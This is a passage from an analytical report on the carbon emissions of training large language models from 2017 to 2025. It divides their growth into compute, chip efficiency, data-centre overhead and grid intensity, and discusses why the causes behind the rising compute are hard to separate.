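| GShard | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 4.8 gross | 0.201 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 179 | 72.2 gross | 0.403 |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 456 | 40.2 net | 0.088 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 1,066, without overhead | 352 net | 0.33 |
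| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion | – | 1,432, estimated | – |

All five models are Transformers trained on very large collections of text, yet the highest published emissions figure is about 300 times the lowest. The gap would narrow if every run had used the average American grid, but GShard would still have emitted only 10 t, compared with 77 t for Switch Transformer, 196 t for GLaM and about 500 t for Gopher.

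The extra emissions did not always bring much better performance. Du and colleagues list scores for GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG on eight tasks, with the models given a few examples of each. Megatron-Turing NLG did better on five and GLaM on three. The gap exceeded 2.2 points on only one task, choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, where Megatron-Turing NLG led by 82.4 to 77.2.

### The forecast of a plateau

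In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of machine-learning training would "at first plateau and then shrink" during this decade if all machine-learning communities adopted the four practices behind the 747-fold reduction for the 2017 Transformer. They estimated that, in general, an efficient model, such as a sparse one, cuts energy use by a factor of 5 to 10, specialised chips by 2 to 5, and a cloud data centre by 1.4 to 2, for a combined factor of 14 to 100. A location with clean electricity cuts emissions by a further factor of 5 to 10, which brings the total reduction in emissions to a factor of 70 to 1,000.

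As evidence that this was already working, they noted that machine learning's share of Google's energy use had stayed between 10% and 15% from 2019 to 2021. Machine learning did 70% to 80% of Google's arithmetic in the week they measured each April, so its chips were using far less energy per operation than the rest of the company's computers. They also cited a study that found data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Forecasters in 2010 had expected energy use to rise by 70%.

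Machine learning's energy use at Google could grow even while its share of the company's total held steady. Google's total electricity use grew from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a constant share means 26% more energy for machine learning. If the share instead rose from 10% to 15%, the limits of the reported range, machine learning's energy use nearly doubled. Patterson and colleagues add that budgets, as well as better technology, may have held the share down. Google's chips and wind power also set it apart from most other organisations.

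Using GLaM as the example for 2021 also favours the forecast. Patterson and colleagues call it the largest language model trained that year, which is true by total parameters. But Megatron-Turing NLG had five and a half times as many active parameters, and even the low estimate of its emissions is 13 times GLaM's.

### Record runs after 2021

The largest runs did not level off. These are some of Stanford HAI's later estimates:

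| Year | Model | Developer | Emissions (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 5,184 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 8,930 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek | 597 |
| 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 59,200 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 72,816 |

Emissions rose 51-fold in the four years from Megatron-Turing NLG to Grok 4, doubling every eight or nine months. Starting from GPT-3 gives the same rate, so the doubt about the 1,432 t figure hardly affects it. Growth was slower than the six-month doubling up to 2021, but emissions were nowhere near levelling off. The leading chips now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but Stanford HAI notes that developers enlarged their models faster than chips improved.

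These figures vary in quality. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) separates emissions that developers disclosed from outside estimates. Meta disclosed the 8,930 t for Llama 3.1. The paper gives an estimated range of 4,240 t to 18,870 t for GPT-4 and about 545 t for DeepSeek v3, which is close to Stanford HAI's figure.

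DeepSeek v3 is the best evidence for Patterson and colleagues' view of how far good practice can reduce emissions. Training this mixture-of-experts model emitted about a fifteenth as much carbon as training Llama 3.1, although it has 671 billion parameters to Llama 3.1's 405 billion. But one developer's efficient run doesn't prevent another from training a far larger model.

### The field as a whole

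Patterson and colleagues' forecast covered the emissions of all training, which could rise or fall while the largest runs kept growing. The emissions of Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, correspond to about 170 GWh of electricity on the average American grid. Machine learning at Google, including inference, used roughly nine times as much in 2020, about 1,500 GWh on the low estimate.

The closest thing to a field-wide estimate covers only open models. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They used disclosed emissions or energy where they could. Otherwise they estimated each run's training compute and multiplied it by the hardware's energy use per operation, the data centre's overhead, an allowance for restarts and delays, and the carbon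 intensity of the likely region. Where the compute was unknown, they inferred emissions from the number of parameters or from similar models.

Annual emissions rose nearly 90-fold, from about 450 t in 2020–21 to over 40,000 t in 2024–25. All the models together emitted about 60,000 t, give or take 24,000 t. For 292 models whose developers had disclosed a figure, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of it, and errors of that size are too small to explain the rise.

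The choice of models may exaggerate the rise. The 450 t for 2020–21 is less than GPT-3's emissions alone, because it excludes GPT-3 and the other large models of the time, which were never on Hugging Face. Selecting models by download count may also favour recent ones. Adding the published figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG raises the early total to about 2,800 t, and adding those for Grok 3 and Grok 4 raises the late total to about 172,000 t. That is still a 60-fold rise, though both totals leave out many closed models and all the routine training companies do for their own products.

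A few very large runs dominate the total here too. Wang and colleagues estimate 8,176 t for Llama 3.1 405B, about a seventh of the emissions of all 5,227 models. Fine-tuned models contributed only about 4,000 t of the 60,000 t. That small share bears on a warning from Raza and colleagues that cheaper training encourages people to make more models, a rebound effect, and that the many adapted versions of an open model can together outweigh the original. They suggest that the versions of Llama 3 took between half and three times the original's 7.7 million GPU-hours. But they cite only 146 documented versions, at no more than 500 GPU-hours each, which comes to at most 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the original. Undocumented versions would add to this, but reaching even half of the original would take 7,700 versions at 500 GPU-hours each.

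The rebound argument is more convincing for large runs, because developers have repeatedly used efficiency gains to train larger models. Patterson and colleagues' condition has also not been met. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models emitted about 60% more per unit of training compute than models trained from scratch. They attribute the difference to smaller and less efficient computing facilities. Runs on Nvidia's H100 chips emitted 56% less than comparable runs on A100 chips, so anyone still using older chips could cut emissions substantially by switching.

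The forecast runs to the end of the decade, so emissions could still fall before then. Wang and colleagues expect emissions from popular open models to grow more slowly, from about 40,000 t in 2024 to 94,000 t in 2035, but not to fall. Their projection follows the International Energy Agency's outlook for electricity use by AI data centres, which includes inference, so it is weak evidence about training.

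## What the cases share and why the causes are hard to separate

A training run's emissions equal its compute multiplied by the energy used per operation, the data centre's overhead and the carbon intensity of the grid. Google and OpenAI measured the first three factors for several large runs, so each factor's contribution to the growth between two models can be calculated. Nearly all the growth came from compute. The measurements don't show why developers used so much more compute, and the likely reasons (Transformers, unlabelled text, architecture search, money and chips) are much harder to separate.

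### Dividing the growth into physical factors

The formula for emissions can start from compute instead of accelerator-hours:

Emissions = compute ÷ operations per unit of energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Patterson and colleagues give all the inputs for three runs. Operations per joule are the chip's measured speed divided by its measured power, since a watt is one joule per second.

| | Transformer (big) on P100s | T5 | GPT-3 |
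|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 4.05 × 10²² | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Billion FLOP per joule | 22.6 | 147 | 74.5 |
| PUE | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.429 | 0.545 | 0.429 |
| Emissions (t) | 0.136 | 46.7 | 552 |

From the Transformer to GPT-3, compute rose 19,500 times. Better chips took back a factor of 3.3 and a more efficient data centre a factor of 1.45:

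19,500 ÷ 3.3 ÷ 1.45 × 1 ≈ 4,070

The grid contributes nothing here only because Patterson and colleagues assumed the average American grid for both runs. If GPT-3 had run on the local grids of Google's American data centres, the rise would have been between 1,900-fold and 4,500-fold.

The step from T5 to GPT-3 looks quite different:

7.75 × 1.97 × 0.98 × 0.79 ≈ 11.8

From T5 to GPT-3, compute rose 7.8 times but energy rose 15 times, because OpenAI's V100s performed about half as many operations per joule as Google's TPU v3 chips. Emissions rose 11.8 times, less than energy, because T5 ran on Taiwan's carbon-heavy grid. Operations per joule also depend on the software and the model. The same type of TPU performed 140 billion FLOP per joule on Switch Transformer and 167 billion on GShard.

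Compute is the number of parameters multiplied by the arithmetic per parameter, which grows with the amount of training text. GPT-3 had about 830 times as many parameters as the Transformer and did about 23 times as much arithmetic per parameter. Compared with T5, it had 16 times the parameters but did half the arithmetic per parameter, so the increase in compute from T5 to GPT-3 came entirely from the larger model.

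The formula includes the increase in model size but doesn't explain it. OpenAI's model was 830 times as large as Google's 2017 model, but Google could have trained a model of that size in 2017 only if it had had the chips, enough text, a design that would benefit from the size and a reason to pay for it.

### Three runs from one study

Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of three runs that differed in architecture and in whether the training text was labelled. ELMo, a recurrent network that learned from unlabelled text, emitted 119 kg. The big Transformer learned from labelled translations and emitted 87 kg. BERT-base combined the newer Transformer architecture with unlabelled text and emitted 652 kg. At first glance, adopting either the Transformer or unlabelled text alone seems to have made little difference, while adopting both raised emissions at least fivefold.

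Strubell and colleagues used the same PUE and carbon intensity for ELMo, the Transformer and BERT, and the power per GPU, including a share of the rest of the machine's power, was between 173 W and 189 W for each. The emissions therefore differ almost entirely because the GPU-hours differ. Training took about 1,010 GPU-hours for ELMo, 670 for the Transformer and 5,070 for BERT. Those hours depended on how much computing each team could afford and when it chose to stop.

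The models' tasks and sizes also changed. The Transformer, with 213 million parameters, translated sentences, while ELMo (94 million) and BERT-base (110 million) produced general representations of text. The BERT emissions figure is probably for Nvidia's run of BERT-Large. Google's own BERT-base run, at Strubell and colleagues' PUE and carbon intensity, would have emitted about 230 kg, only twice as much as ELMo.

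The comparison also lacks a fourth case, a recurrent network trained on labelled data, such as Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT. Assuming the same PUE and carbon intensity, and that the chips drew their rated power, GNMT's main training run emitted about 1,420 kg.

| | Labelled translations | Unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | GNMT: about 1,420 kg | ELMo: 119 kg |
| Transformer | Transformer (big): 87 kg | BERT-base: 652 kg |

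Switching to the Transformer cut emissions 16-fold with labelled data but raised them 5.5-fold with unlabelled text. Switching from labelled data to unlabelled text cut emissions 12-fold for recurrent networks but raised them 7.5-fold for Transformers. None of these four figures is a credible estimate of the effect of architecture or data, because differences in the amount of computing outweigh both. Google trained GNMT on 96 GPUs for six days, while ELMo's developers used three GPUs for two weeks. The amount of computing varied widely even with the same architecture. RoBERTa kept BERT-Large's architecture, but even its one-day version took about five times as many GPU-hours as Nvidia's BERT-Large run.

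### Causes that arrived together

In most of the cases, someone finds a way to reach a given quality with less compute, and developers then use more compute to go beyond it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. On AlexNet's own hardware, that would have cut its emissions from about 24 kg to half a kilogram. Yet by 2019, Google was emitting more than 12 t to train one image classifier.

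The causes also depend on each other. A Transformer can use more chips at once than a recurrent network can, but it soon exhausts a labelled dataset, so a long run needs unlabelled text. Unlabelled text was available long before 2018, but recurrent networks took too long to train on it at scale. Large clusters of chips are worth buying only if a model design can use them. Taking away the Transformer, unlabelled text or large clusters would probably have prevented much of the growth, so most of it could be attributed to any one of them.

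Ho and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate better methods from greater scale, though they studied how well models predict text, not emissions. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its size and amount of training text, as in DeepMind's Chinchilla work. The equation multiplies both quantities by a constant factor for each passing year, so a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. This factor measures progress in algorithms.

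By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues caution that they saw no gain near 22,000-fold between any two models in their data.

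They also estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. They add that this may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute. When they removed the Transformers from the data and estimated progress from the other models, the interval ran from −31 to 35 months, which was too wide to be useful. They write that improved algorithms and greater scale arrived at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

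Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching from recurrent networks to Transformers was worth 352 times as much compute, while Ho and colleagues' estimate at about that level is 6.6 times. Most of the disagreement arises because Ho and colleagues' main equation gives all architectures the same scaling behaviour, so the Transformer's advantage hardly changes with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, let the two architectures improve at different rates.

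Suppose that the reducible part of the error falls as C^−a for recurrent networks and as C^−b for Transformers, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, a recurrent network needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two:

Advantage = k × C^(b/a − 1), where k is a constant

Because b is larger than a, the advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rises 63% a year while compute rises 4.1-fold, so the advantage is roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.35. Every eightfold increase in compute roughly doubles it. Over the 19,500-fold increase in compute from the Transformer to GPT-3, the advantage would have grown about 30-fold.

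Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 352 from small models, and it changes considerably with the gap between the exponents. They also warn that little research exists on how best to scale recurrent networks, so better settings might narrow the gap. But if they are even roughly right, no single number can describe how much of the growth the Transformer caused, because its value depended on how much compute developers used, which in turn depended on its value.

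### The share depends on the order

The physical factors multiply, so the size of each is the same whatever order they are taken in. For example, better chips cut emissions by a factor of 3.3 whether applied to the Transformer's run or to GPT-3's. For the causes behind the growth in compute, the size assigned to each depends on the order.

The order in which changes are counted can determine whether the Transformer appears to reduce emissions or to cause most of their growth. In an example with invented numbers, training a recurrent network on labelled data emits 100 kg. Switching only the architecture to a Transformer lowers this to 50 kg, changing only the data raises it to 200 kg, and changing both raises it to 1,000 kg. If the architecture is counted first, it accounts for −50 kg of the 900 kg increase and the data for 950 kg. If the data is counted first, it accounts for 100 kg and the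 architecture for 800 kg.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example, the architecture gets 375 kg and the data 525 kg. The shares always add up to the total, but the average is a convention for splitting the joint effect and doesn't identify what caused it.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in predicting text:

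| From | To | Larger models | More text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | Improved recurrent network (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Improved recurrent network (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Improved recurrent network (2016) | GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

Even in the step that introduced the Transformer, better algorithms are credited with only about a fifth of the improvement in quality. These shares of quality don't translate into shares of emissions. A larger model adds to a run's emissions directly. A better algorithm lowers the emissions needed for a given quality, but developers may respond with a larger run, and the table counts all of that larger run as scale.

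The value of one improvement also depends on which others are already in place. Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes to a small model separately, and the product of the gains was 21.7-fold. Making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, so multiplying the separate results overstated the total almost threefold.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with recurrent networks, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers and so shows no yearly improvement.

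Estimates of algorithmic progress since 2021 differ even more widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold in Ho and colleagues' data. The accompanying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives 5-fold a year for the LLaMA models if one follows the most capable models, or 8-fold if one follows those with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and it includes training after pre-training.

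According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing the assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and much of the apparent progress in algorithms may be due to better data. People inside the companies have better information but have published little of it so far. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found for the period up to 2023. He added that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have usually been too high. Emissions estimates based on such figures would also be too high.

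### Work that nobody reports and runs that nobody sees

Most published figures cover only the final training run, and this can reverse the apparent effect of architecture search on energy use. In final runs alone, the Evolved Transformer used a quarter less energy than the ordinary Transformer. If all the search energy is attributed to the first Evolved Transformer, that model used nearly 190 times as much as the ordinary one.

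Because final-run figures leave out preliminary work, they also make the other causes harder to separate. For example, they can't show whether tuning a Transformer takes more or fewer attempts than tuning a convolutional network. Patterson and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't check a paper's account of its preliminary work because they can't repeat that work. They suggest that researchers might study enough whole projects to find a rule of thumb for estimating a project's footprint from its last run. Strubell and colleagues' whole project used about 2,000 times as much as its last run, while BLOOM's used 2.7 times as much, so one rule is unlikely to fit both small and large models.

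Selection causes a subtler problem. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sampled new designs that came close to the best results of their time, and other datasets favour famous models even more strongly. A model can reach that standard through a clever design or a great deal of compute, so models with neither seldom get into the sample. Among the sampled models, the cleverer designs will therefore tend to have used less compute, even if clever designs don't reduce compute use in general.

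Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill that tries to correct Ho and colleagues' estimate for a related bias, the link between a model's scale and its measured efficiency. The correction may lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Failed runs are also missing from the published record. If a company trained a very large recurrent network in 2018 and got poor results, it probably didn't publish them, even though that run would be the best available evidence on what the Transformer changed.

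### Money and chips

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia list only technical explanations for the largest runs in their survey, but those runs also required money and access to chips. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems published since 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After about 2010, before AlexNet, it began doubling every four to nine months, with a central estimate of 5.7. Growth that fast means developers were buying more chips and running them for longer.

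The growth rate of training compute hardly changed around 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Excluding the very largest systems, compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. It doubled every 6.0 months for vision models, which mostly remained convolutional until 2020, and every 4.8 months for language models. If Transformers and unlabelled text had driven the growth, language models should have pulled clearly ahead of vision models after 2017.

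There is some evidence that it did. Sevilla and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of parameters in language models began doubling every four to eight months between 2016 and 2018, rather than every 18 to 24 months as before. The intervals around all these figures are wide. A steady trend could also result from several causes in succession, each taking over as the last one ran out.

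Sevilla and colleagues see a separate group of systems from late 2015 onward, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. These systems all came from large companies and used about a hundred times as much compute as the main trend. Compute in this group doubled only about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues separated the two groups by eye, justified the split afterwards with a statistical threshold, and say they aren't confident in it. If the distinction is real, part of the hundred-thousandfold rise in the AI Index series is a one-time jump, because the series starts with AlexNet in the main group and ends with systems in the large-company group.

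The most useful case in this group for separating the causes is AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute. AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network, not a Transformer, and learned from games against itself instead of an unlabelled corpus. It used more compute than Meena or T5, so those were record runs only among language models. At GPT-3's energy per operation and on the same grid, AlphaGo Zero would have emitted about 370 t, although its actual chips may have been much more or less efficient. A company willing to pay could therefore do a run of that size in 2017 without any of the survey's three causes.

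Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside estimates of what such runs cost: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. At Strubell and colleagues' average US price of $0.12 per kWh, GPT-3's electricity would have cost about $154,000, or 3% of the total. Electricity was too cheap to limit training runs, but the budget for chips did limit them, and energy use followed that budget closely. Patterson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a chip's rated power and the total cost of owning it, across four generations of TPUs.

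Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slower growth among the largest systems, but don't test any of them. Chips were scarce from 2020 to 2022, and in 2021 graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price. Splitting one model across thousands of chips required specialist engineers, and few organisations had them. Budgets were also limited, and even OpenAI's $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft had to cover all its experiments. Some companies may simply have stopped publishing their largest models.

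### Studies that could separate the causes

The obvious experiment would repeat the comparison of ELMo, BERT, GNMT and the Transformer under controlled conditions. Researchers would train recurrent networks and Transformers, each on labelled and on unlabelled data, with the same chips and the same series of compute budgets, and score them all on the same tasks. Measuring the energy each run uses would show how much each combination needs to reach a given quality and how the differences change with scale.

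The experiment would emit much less carbon than training GPT-3 did. If the compute budgets were one, ten and a hundred times the big Transformer's, and the smallest run took 40 kWh, as it did on TPU v2 chips, then running all four combinations at each budget would use about 18 MWh. That would emit 7.6 t on the average American grid. Ten attempts at each run, to find good settings, would raise this to 76 t, about a seventh of GPT-3's emissions. Recurrent networks would need more energy because they leave parallel chips partly idle.

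Parts of this already exist. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two architectures over a range of compute, though only with small models and one kind of data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, crosses model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. The oldest dataset has about nine billion tokens from web pages linked by Reddit users, and the newest draws on far more of the web and is much better filtered. Patel and Han write that a naive interpretation would attribute most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 to better data. Their experiment measures model quality, so a version for emissions would also have to record energy use.

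An experiment of this kind can show how much compute a given quality takes, but not how much OpenAI would have spent in 2020 without the Transformer, which a full account of the growth needs. Evidence on that would have to come from budgets. The chip shortage offers one possible test of whether supply limited emissions, since Google designs its own chips and most other developers had to buy theirs. If the shortage slowed the buyers' runs while Google's kept growing as before, supply was holding emissions down. But the comparison would be shaky with only a handful of large runs a year.

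Records of whole projects would help show how much search and tuning added to emissions. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia call for studies of how energy divides between pre-training and fine-tuning, and for a central place to report emissions. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Google was building an internal tool to log the training process and planned to add energy use to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, one of three measures it wants to make public. The same breakdown for the projects behind GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG would show how much of their emissions came from experiments, and their developers may still have the logs.
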